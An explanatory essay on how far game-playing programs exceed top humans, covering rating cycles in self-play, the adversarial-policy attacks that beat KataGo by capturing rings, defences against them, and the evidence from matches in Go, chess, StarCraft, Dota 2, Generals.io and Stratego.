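Some narrowing at the top is inevitable, because a perfect player who plays both colours can't lose a match and so can't belong to a cycle. A search program can play perfectly or nearly so on a tiny board, but on a full-sized board, even a rating far above the best humans doesn't show that a program is close to perfect. The successful attacks on KataGo suggest that a very highly rated program can still have a serious weakness.

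### How self-play can go round in a circle

Suppose a game has three styles, and A scores 76% against B, B against C, and C against A. A 76% score corresponds to a lead of about 200 Elo points. If a program trains only against its latest version, each new version learns the style that beats the previous one, and after three changes the program is back to its original style. If its developers add up the gains, its rating has risen by about 600 points. After 30 changes, the rating has risen by about 6,000 points, but the program is no stronger than at the beginning.

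Each of those gains is real against the previous version, but they don't add up. Playing the newest version against the one from three changes earlier would show this, because the score would be 50%. Testing only against recent versions can miss the problem if the cycle is longer than the list of versions in the test.

Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this kind of training with the players from their experiments. They started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with one that beat the group on average. To make the task harder, they always chose the weakest player that qualified. Small groups went round in cycles, but groups above a certain size reached the best player in almost all the experiments, because they contained enough different styles that a newcomer couldn't get in by exploiting just one. Sanjaya and colleagues got a similar result with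 their chess data, where groups of 50 or more were large enough.

In a game where a single rating per player explains all the results, training against one opponent is enough to improve against every opponent, so ordinary self-play works. AlphaGo Zero's steady progress is consistent with Go being such a game but doesn't prove it.

### AlphaStar's league

Agents trained by self-play in StarCraft tend to lose the ability to beat older strategies. To counter this, DeepMind kept past versions of AlphaStar in a league and trained new versions against all of them. A version that beat its latest rival but could no longer beat an older one would therefore lose games in training, which would push it to relearn the skill.

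The league also included exploiters, players trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter doesn't need to be good at the game in general. If it finds a trick that beats a main player, that player then faces the trick in training and can learn to defend against it.

Czarnecki and colleagues report that cycles began to appear in AlphaStar's results as the exploiters joined. The earlier players had looked easier to rank, partly because nobody had yet trained opponents to exploit them. A consistent ranking within a pool is therefore weak evidence that a program has no exploitable weakness. The evidence is stronger when the pool includes exploiters, but they can reveal only the weaknesses that their training finds.

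### Inferring results against an unfamiliar opponent

Multidimensional Elo predicts the gap between two players from the difference in their ratings plus an adjustment for how their styles interact. When a highly rated program meets an opponent unlike any in its pool, the adjustment is unknown, even if the two ratings are on the same scale. A program with an 800-point lead remains the favourite unless the adjustment favours its opponent by more than 800 points.

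An adjustment that large seems unlikely for an opponent who learned the game in the usual way and plays to win, especially if the program has beaten many different kinds of player. The rating is then good evidence about who will win, though not about the exact score. It is much weaker evidence about an opponent who has studied the program to find a style that beats it, because that opponent is looking for the largest adjustment available.

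Top human players fall between these cases. They learned chess or Go normally, but they were not in the engines' pools, and some prepare specifically for the program they are about to face. An engine with a very high rating would probably beat them, but only games against them can measure how much the difference in style matters.

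## How did an amateur beat a Go program rated above every professional?

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, a public Go server. The bot was a version of the open-source program KataGo. Pelrine's method came from an adversarial policy, a program trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general. He and other researchers had trained it to beat KataGo. Novices can beat this program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that should make KataGo far stronger than any human.

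### How strong was KataGo?

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack, which the researchers first published in 2022 and later strengthened. An earlier attack by Timbers and colleagues had beaten a version of AlphaZero, but that version's rating was too uncertain to show it was superhuman, so KataGo was a better test.

KataGo combines a neural network's judgement with a search through possible continuations. Its visits setting controls roughly how many positions it examines before each move. To estimate the rating of the best network of mid-2022 on the goratings.org scale, the researchers used a chain of programs:

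| Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Top professional at the time | – | 3,845 |
| Early version of ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | +400 | 4,245 |
| Final version of ELF OpenGo, 80,000 visits | +150 | 4,395 |
| 2019 KataGo network, 80,000 visits | 0 | 4,395 |
| 2019 KataGo network, 1,600 visits | −834 | 3,561 |
| 2022 KataGo network, no search | −823 | 2,738 |
| 2022 KataGo network, 512 visits | +1,762 | 4,500 |

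The 400-point lead in the second row is an assumption. The early version of ELF won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked between third and thirtieth in the world. A 20–0 record is compatible with a true score as low as 83%, or a lead of about 280 points. That lead would put KataGo at about 4,380, still more than 500 points above the top professional.

The large gaps in the last three rows come from games between KataGo networks, so self-play bias probably inflates them. However, the chain goes down by 1,657 points and back up by 1,762, so the errors mostly cancel. If all three gaps were double their true size, correcting them would lower the final figure by only about 50 points. The chain also assumes that rating gaps add up from one program to the next, but this assumption fails when KataGo plays the adversary.

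### Training a program to beat one opponent

The adversary started from random play, with a much smaller network than KataGo's. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. A self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, though they didn't need to see its weights.

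An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started it against an early, weak version. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the 2022 network playing without search, they raised KataGo's visits in steps to 131,072. For most of these steps, they required a 75% win rate before moving on.

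The first adversary the researchers trained won on a technicality. A Go game ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a modest amount of search or a hard-coded rule against passing early was enough to defeat it. The researchers then trained a second adversary against a version of KataGo with this rule, and it learned to capture a large group of stones instead.

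The second adversary's training took about 14% of the computing power that the researchers estimated for KataGo's, and about 1 million games compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version with roughly half as much training already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The final version had these results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
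|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is imprecise, because 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. But KataGo lost most of the games even with 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but it doesn't always prevent them. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing move after 1,600 visits against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. In five positions from games that KataGo lost to the final version at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

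### The ring that KataGo fails to save

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary begins with a small group that looks dead, meaning it could not avoid capture. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that connect into a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo could still save the ring, often just by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. The ring is usually so large that losing it decides the game.

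In a typical game that Pelrine analysed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started the small group at move 20 and began closing in at move 74. Before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. In the games KataGo loses, its estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

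David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. One test supports the idea that the ring shape matters. The researchers changed the colour of a single stone in a real position, which broke the ring without changing which groups were alive or what the best moves were. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

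### Novices beat the program that beats KataGo

The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beating it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, or 17 grades below first dan.

One flaw in these tests is that the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, so it had a poor model of how they would play. The researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some older KataGo networks.

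KataGo easily beats ordinary amateurs. Bots running a slightly older network with no search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on KGS. The results therefore form a cycle in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

The cycle is far too large to be a small error in the ratings. GnuGo, which DeepMind rated at 431, ranks around 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, so the adversary's results against people would give the adversary a rating below 431. KataGo is rated at about 4,500 with only 512 visits. A gap of 4,000 points implies odds of ten billion to one in KataGo's favour, but the adversary beats KataGo about 36 times for each game it loses.

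### Playing the method by hand

*Adversarial policies in Go*, from the same website, lists Pelrine as a 6-dan player, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. He studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap himself. He also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he had no computer help during the 15 games.

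Pelrine's 14 wins are compatible with a true win rate between about 68% and nearly 100%. He also beat the same bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A professional given a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, settings at which even top professionals normally lose.

His win against Leela Zero shows that the weakness isn't specific to KataGo. The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, and still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Other people have since used the method to beat ELF, Leela Zero, and two more strong programs, FineArt and Sai.

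### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 of its games against a new network at 1,600 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they tested later networks from Wu's training on attack positions. Second, they trained their own network over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. Third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.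 Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

This table gives the attackers' win rates, with the defender's visits in brackets:

| Defending network | Earlier attack | Newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
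| Nine rounds of training | About 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Each network resisted the earlier attack but lost to a new one. All the new attacks in the table capture a ring, but its size, its position or the stones inside it differ. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but training a network on one didn't prepare it for the next. The attack on the May 2024 network needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training because it started from an existing adversary. KataGo's own training had taken more than 41,000 GPU-days by then.

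The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the defences also weakened KataGo's play. At equal search, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the nine-round network, a lead of about 115 Elo points. The vision transformer was also weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to play at the level of top humans.

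Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The December 2023 network would needlessly let its opponent capture two stones, and then couldn't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. After Wu added examples to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. People can carry out several of the newer attacks too. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand, although the network was playing without search.

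The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo had just started releasing stronger networks with a larger design, but the researchers left them out because their software didn't yet support them. We therefore can't tell from these results whether KataGo's 2026 networks have the same weakness. The repeated failures up to 2024 are a reason to doubt any claim of a complete repair that is based only on tests against old attacks.

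### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The attack arguably changes very little. People who play ordinary Go lose to KataGo, and its 2026 match with the leading professional Shin Jin-seo is a better guide to how far ahead it is. The adversary has hardly any general skill at Go, and Pelrine needed a computer to discover the method for him. The test was also harsher than any a human champion faces, because nobody can play a million practice games against an exact copy of a champion who never learns from defeat. We don't know what weaknesses such a search would find in a human champion.

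The other side can point out that Pelrine played legal moves under normal conditions. Players routinely study their opponents, and humans can use a method even if a computer found it. If a 6-dan amateur can win 14 games out of 15 this way, a top professional presumably could too. The comparison with a human champion is also limited, because the program makes a mistake that a beginner can avoid. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no ordinarily skilled person could take over from it at some point in a game and reliably do much better. None of the networks they tested met this standard.

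I think both sides are right, but about different claims. Average-case strength is a program's score against the opponents it usually meets, and worst-case strength is its score against whichever opponent does best against it. Suppose KataGo scores 99% against each of 99 ordinary opponents and 7% against one who knows the attack. Its average is 98%, but its worst case is 7%. The 2022 network was very probably superhuman against professionals who played as they normally do, but the claim that it would beat any human, however well prepared, was false.

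### Why ratings and matches had missed it

The weakness could not have shown up in any rating list before someone exploited it, because nothing led the listed programs to aim for a ring. Several of the other top programs also had the weakness.

Even adding the adversary to the rating list might not have revealed KataGo's weakness. If the adversary had played only KataGo, a standard Elo fit would have placed it about 620 points above KataGo, at more than 5,100, close to AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. KataGo's rating wouldn't have changed, because the adversary's high rating would fully explain the losses.

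If the adversary had also lost many games to novices, its rating would be very low, and its wins would lower KataGo's rating more than wins by a stronger player would. If KataGo had scored 99% in 1,000 games against opponents with settled ratings and then lost ten games to this low-rated adversary, its rating would fall by about 120 points. The drop would make KataGo look slightly weaker, but it wouldn't show that KataGo loses nearly every game to a particular opponent.

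Professionals were unlikely to find the weakness because they were trying to play well. The adversary opens with bad moves, gives up much of the board and adds stones to a group that looks dead, which would lose against a sound opponent. Large rings are also very rare in normal games. If a usable one appeared once in 200 games, a 20-game series like ELF's would have about a 90% chance of not including one. A professional who did get one would still have to notice that KataGo had misjudged it.

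Many professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019. As far as the researchers know, none of them had exploited the weakness before the adversary did.

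## What does a match against top humans show that a rating cannot?

A match shows how a program scores against top humans, which a rating can only estimate. It also connects the human and machine rating pools without a chain of other programs in between. The human players learned the game separately from the program, so they are less likely than its earlier versions to share its blind spots. Readers don't need an anchor or a conversion formula to understand the result, because the rules of the game decide who won. However, a good result against people doesn't prove that a program can beat every possible opponent, as KataGo's weakness shows.

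However, most matches are too short to measure a large difference in strength, and the result can depend on the time limits, the hardware and how well the human could prepare.

### AlphaGo's matches on even terms

AlphaGo played professionals on even terms on four occasions. It first played Fan Hui, in October 2015. According to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, they played a formal game each morning and a fast one each afternoon. Each side had an hour and then 30 seconds a move in the formal games, and 30 seconds a move from the start in the fast ones. A University of Alberta page gives longer limits, but the British account is probably more reliable because it draws on a discussion with Fan Hui. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the fast ones 3–2. These wins were not evidence of superhuman play, because Fan Hui ranked only about 630th in the world.

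Lee Sedol, then ranked fifth on goratings.org, was a much harder opponent. He played five games against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, with two hours per player, and Google DeepMind (2016) offered the winner $1 million. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games around the new year of 2017. *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs* (Morris, 2017) describes the games as unofficial and lists Ke Jie, the reigning world champion, among the losers. Nearly all of the games were fast, with well under a minute a move. In May 2017, Ke Jie played AlphaGo again in a formal match with three hours a side and lost 3–0. These slower games partly make up for the speed of the online ones, but three games is a small sample, which the 60 online wins partly offset.

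### Forecasts before the Lee Sedol match

Before the Seoul match, the published ratings strongly favoured Lee. The October version of AlphaGo was rated 3,140 and Lee 3,515. A user of Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast events, put these numbers into an Elo calculator and got a 10% chance for AlphaGo. That is the chance of winning a single game, but the user treated it as the chance of winning the match. A player who wins 10% of games wins a best-of-five match only about 1% of the time.

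The same user then raised the forecast to 15%, because DeepMind was probably still improving AlphaGo, and to 25%, because the site's combined forecast stood at 55%. In another discussion on Good Judgment Open, a forecaster with an excellent record gave AlphaGo an 8% chance, while others gave it more than 60%. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) shows a final forecast of 98%, but the question stayed open until 12 March, when AlphaGo already led 2–0, so this wasn't a pre-match prediction.

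Go players made similar calculations. One participant in the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* noted that Lee was 600 points above Fan Hui, while AlphaGo was only about 200 points above Fan. CTV News reported that Lee, judging AlphaGo by its October games, predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but thought the result would be hard to guess a year or two later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reported that he was less sure of a clean sweep on the eve of the match, after hearing how the program worked.

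If the October ratings had still applied, AlphaGo would have had only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of winning at least four of the five games. According to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October version would have lost to Lee, so the ratings may have been about right for that version. But Silver and colleagues report that the version in Seoul had larger networks and more training, and that it had learned to judge positions from games played by the full program, while the October version had learned from games played by its policy network alone.

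Outsiders were therefore using the rating of a program that DeepMind had already replaced, and only DeepMind could test the new one. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told Haikara that internal tests had made the team confident, but that "the true test" was playing someone of Lee's calibre. The match settled whether the new program could beat Lee, after predictions based on the public ratings had been badly wrong and the private tests had left some doubt.

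### How much a score can show

Five games are too few to measure AlphaGo's strength precisely. The 95% confidence interval for its 4–1 win over Lee runs from a true win rate of about 28% to one of 99.5%, which is equivalent to being anywhere from about 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to 920 points stronger. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games.

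Winning every game sets a lower limit on a program's strength but no upper limit. A program with a true win rate of p wins 60 games in a row with probability p^60, which is 5% when p is 0.951. We can therefore be 95% confident that AlphaGo Master's win rate in those conditions was at least about 95%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 516 points. A lead of 1,600 points would also almost always produce 60 straight wins.

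This table applies the same calculation to all four events. It gives one-sided 95% lower bounds, so the figure for Lee's match is slightly higher than the bottom of the interval above.

| AlphaGo's result | Lower bound on its win rate | Same, as a rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games, 5–0 | 55% | +34 |
| Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 34% | −113 |
| Online professionals, 60–0 | 95% | +516 |
| Ke Jie, 3–0 | 37% | −94 |

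Only the online games show on their own that Master was far ahead of its opponents. They are consistent with its published rating of 4,858, which would put it about 1,160 points above a 3,700-rated professional. But they don't confirm that rating, because a lead half that size would still produce 60 straight wins about one time in eight.

Measuring a very large rating lead accurately would take an impractical number of games. Measuring a program's lead to within 100 points either way takes about 70 games if it scores around 80%, but about 1,200 if it scores 99%. No professional is likely to play 1,200 serious games against a program that nearly always wins, so human matches can't show whether a rating 1,000 or 1,500 points above the best humans is correct. Even the two matches that DeepMind used to set the level of AlphaGo Zero's ratings left hundreds of points of uncertainty.

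All these calculations assume that each game has the same chance of a win and that one result does not affect the next. This is doubtful when a person plays the same program repeatedly, because people learn, get tired and lose confidence. According to commentary in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee tried some varied moves at the end of the third game to learn more about AlphaGo. His win in the next game may be a coincidence, but a person who finds a weakness in an unchanging program can use it again.

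Repetition can also make a program look too strong. Ten wins that all rely on the same surprise provide less information than ten wins of different kinds. If Master's 60 games provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the lower bound on its win rate would fall from 95% to 86%, and the lower bound on its lead would fall from 516 points to about 320. Master would still be well ahead, so doubts about independence affect the estimated size of its lead much more than the conclusion that it was ahead.

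### Chess matches from Deep Blue to Deep Fritz

The famous chess matches came earlier and were less conclusive than people often assume. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in 1997, a year after he had beaten an earlier version 4–2. In 2005, Hydra, which ran on specialised hardware, easily beat Michael Adams, who was ranked seventh in the world. Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006.

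Draws make exact calculations harder. One simple test is to leave them out and ask how often an equally strong engine would win at least as many of the remaining games:

| Match, six games each | Engine's wins, draws and losses | Score | Implied lead | Chance if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 2, 3, 1 | 58% | 58 | 50% |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5, 1, 0 | 92% | 417 | 3% |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 2, 4, 0 | 67% | 120 | 25% |

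Deep Blue's victory showed that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, but it is very weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have finished 3–3. IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine, so nobody could test the result with more games.

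The result of Kramnik's match also depended partly on one blunder, when he overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game. That loss still counts, since making fewer such blunders is one of an engine's real advantages. But the match had only two decisive games, so the blunder accounts for half of the evidence. Hydra's result is much stronger statistically, although Adams wasn't the best player in the world.

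Serious matches on even terms between top humans and engines largely stopped after 2006. The world champion had lost to a program running on an ordinary computer, and engines were improving every year. A match that everyone expects the engine to win offers little to sponsors or to a champion with a reputation to protect. Organisers turned instead to games in which the engine gives the human a head start.

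As a result, today's best engines have never played a world champion in a serious match on even terms. The evidence that they are stronger than humans combines the older matches with games between engines. CCRL rated Deep Fritz 10, the program that beat Kramnik, at 2,830, about 770 points below the best engines on its slower list. Even if each of those points equals only 0.4 of a human rating point, the lowest slope Laskos suggested, today's engines are about 300 points stronger than Deep Fritz 10 on the human scale.

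### Conditions that can change the result

Fan Hui won two of his five fast games against AlphaGo and none of his five slow ones, although people often expect engines to benefit most from fast games because humans blunder more in them. This could easily be chance, since two wins placed at random among the ten games would both be in the fast set 22% of the time. But AlphaGo also plays better with more time, so longer games don't necessarily improve a human's chances. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* describes the difference between five seconds a move and one or two minutes a move as "night and day".

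A program's win on a large cluster doesn't show that it would also win on a laptop, because hardware can matter as much as a new version of the program. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that this version won 77% of its games against AlphaGo on a single machine, a lead of about 210 Elo points. AlphaGo used 48 of Google's specialised AI chips in the Seoul match, but AlphaGo Master needed only four.

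Preparation varied even more. Kasparov had no recent Deep Blue games to study, while IBM's team, which included grandmasters, could adjust the program between games. Kramnik received a copy of Deep Fritz before his match and could practise against it. Lee could study AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, but an older version had played them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, AlphaGo stayed the same throughout Lee's match because it would have needed thousands of games to learn anything useful.

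A player who has studied a program for months may do much better than one playing it for the first time. The Korea Times reported that Shin Jin-seo spent months studying KataGo before he beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start in 2026. Pelrine's wins against KataGo depended on studying a method that a computer had found. A short match against an unfamiliar program mostly measures how people do before they have learned how it plays.

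Money and reputation affect how hard people try. Lee played for $1 million in front of a huge audience, while Master's opponents played unofficial games online. Some of them may have experimented or played casually, although it is hard to believe that this explains 60 losses in a row. Developers usually choose when to hold a match and which version to enter, and they are unlikely to arrange a public match when they expect to lose based on their own tests. So even if every game is fair, public matches are not a random sample of a program's abilities during its development.

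### AlphaStar on the human ladder

A developer can avoid some of these problems by entering a program in ordinary online play, where the server chooses its opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this with AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official server for StarCraft II. AlphaStar used an anonymous account and didn't know who its opponents were. The final version played 30 games with each of the game's three races, the armies that players choose between:

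| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

These ratings need no conversion, because AlphaStar earned them in a pool of human players. They are somewhat uncertain, because the final version started from an earlier version's rating and 30 games may not have been enough for the rating to settle. AlphaStar won 83% of its games as Protoss even though the server tries to find opponents of similar strength, so its Protoss rating was probably still too low.

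A program rated above 99.8% of players can still be weaker than the best humans. Among 100,000 ranked players, about 200 would be above that level. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher, told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world-champion level and was vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies.

Because AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, opponents didn't know it was a program and couldn't prepare for it or play strangely against it. The games were therefore a good test of its ordinary strength, but a poor test of how it would do against someone trying to exploit it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test didn't directly measure "its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

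An earlier public game had already shown how much the conditions could matter. The professional Grzegorz Komincz lost five games in a row to one version of AlphaStar and then beat another, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The version that lost had to move its view around the map, as people do, while the earlier one could see all the visible areas at once. Vinyals and colleagues tested a similar restriction on a simpler version of AlphaStar. It lowered the win rate against the game's built-in elite bot from 96% to 87%, a difference of about 220 Elo points. The researchers also limited how quickly the final AlphaStar could act, because unlimited speed would have changed the nature of the game.

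### OpenAI Five and thousands of public games

In April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions of the five-a-side computer game Dota 2, by two games to none. They played a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. A team only as strong as OG would win both games a quarter of the time. Five days later, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, partly to see whether creative or unusual strategies could beat it consistently.

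*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams over four days. Games that the human team abandoned counted as wins for the program, which could have raised the figure slightly, though many of those teams were presumably losing. The result implies a lead of nearly 900 Elo points over the average opponent, but most of the teams were far below professional level. Chance hardly matters with so many games, so the uncertainty about the program's strength comes mainly from not knowing how strong its opponents were.

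The 42 losses came against only 29 teams, so at least 13 were to a team that had already beaten the program. If every team had been equally likely to win and had played a similar number of games, we'd expect fewer than one repeat loss. Some of these teams may have been unusually skilled, and others may have found a strategy that worked more than once. Either way, the program's average win rate of 99.4% doesn't show that some opponents beat it in much more than 0.6% of their games.

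The public test let people try unusual strategies in thousands of games, which a short match against champions could not do. It still covered only the strategies people happened to try over four days. AlphaStar faced better opponents, but its final test had 90 games, so nobody had much chance to learn how to beat it. Neither test had the best human players play a long series of games against the same program.

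### Longer series against the best players

Two more recent projects come closer to doing that. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played on the public ladder for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. The program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. The paper points out that each ranking depends heavily on the previous one, so the ten rankings are not separate pieces of evidence.

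Recalculating everyone's Elo rating from all 173,776 ranked games on the ladder put the program first by about 140 to 160 points, whichever value of K was used. But the estimated chance that some other player was rated at least as high was 0.3% with a K of 10 and 25% with a K of 40, because a higher K makes ratings fluctuate more. Even with a shared pool and many human opponents, confidence in the ranking depended on the choice of K.

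The head-to-head results don't depend on K. The program beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, a 74% win rate with a lower bound of 68%. This is strong evidence of superhuman play, especially since 256 games gave Mithraaaa plenty of chances to adapt. Against shimatetsu, the other top player, the program won 32 games and lost 18. The lower bound on that win rate is only 51%, which barely rules out equal skill. The game also advances every half second, so these results don't show how the program would do if people had longer to think.

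*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of games designed to let a top player adapt to a program. The program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its 40 pieces. It played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They played 20 games over three weeks, which gave him time to rest and look for weaknesses between games. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play.

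Ataraxos won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew four and lost one. That is a score of 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The margin is remarkable for Stratego, where strong players have to take risks and vary their play unpredictably, so even the best lose fairly often. If the two had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of them about once in 3,900 series. Sokota and colleagues report the same calculation but warn that the games were far from independent, because Niemeijer was changing his strategy. Ataraxos couldn't change its own, so learning during the series was more likely to help him than the program.

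Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, so he earned only $300 from his results. A larger prize might have led him to prepare more, though he also had his reputation to defend. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 Stratego World Championship, which makes it less likely that its success depended on one opponent's style.

In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the researchers' program played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players and won all four. These matches are much better tests than a five-game match, but Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness, while the adversary that beat KataGo needed about a million.

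## How far above the best humans are the programs?

Games without a handicap become a poor measure of a program's lead once the human almost always loses. If two players are equal, a gain of 100 Elo points raises a player's expected score from 50% to 64%. If the player already leads by 800 points, the same gain raises it only from 99.0% to 99.4%.

A handicap brings the score back towards 50%, where a difference in strength has the largest effect on the results. The handicap at which both sides score equally measures the gap between them, but in stones or pieces, which have no fixed value in rating points.

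### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. He put two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. White normally receives about 7.5 points, called komi, for moving second, but KataGo received only half a point. Nate Morse, a Go teacher Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, compared the head start to one and a half free moves, worth about 18 points. Shin, who chose the handicap, told Son, a reporter for the Korea JoongAng Daily, that humans can't beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage.

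The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* reports that KataGo ran on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, but the item carries a notice that an AI model wrote it.

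KataGo was still searching a great deal. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it could reportedly search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation is the same as a visit, that is about 50 times the 512 visits researchers assumed when they estimated the 2022 network's rating at 4,500.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo gained from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | About 47 |
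| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

The last column uses the broadcast's estimate that Shin started 18.5 points ahead. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He later lost a fight on the lower side and five stones in the corner, and was an estimated 28.8 points behind when he resigned.

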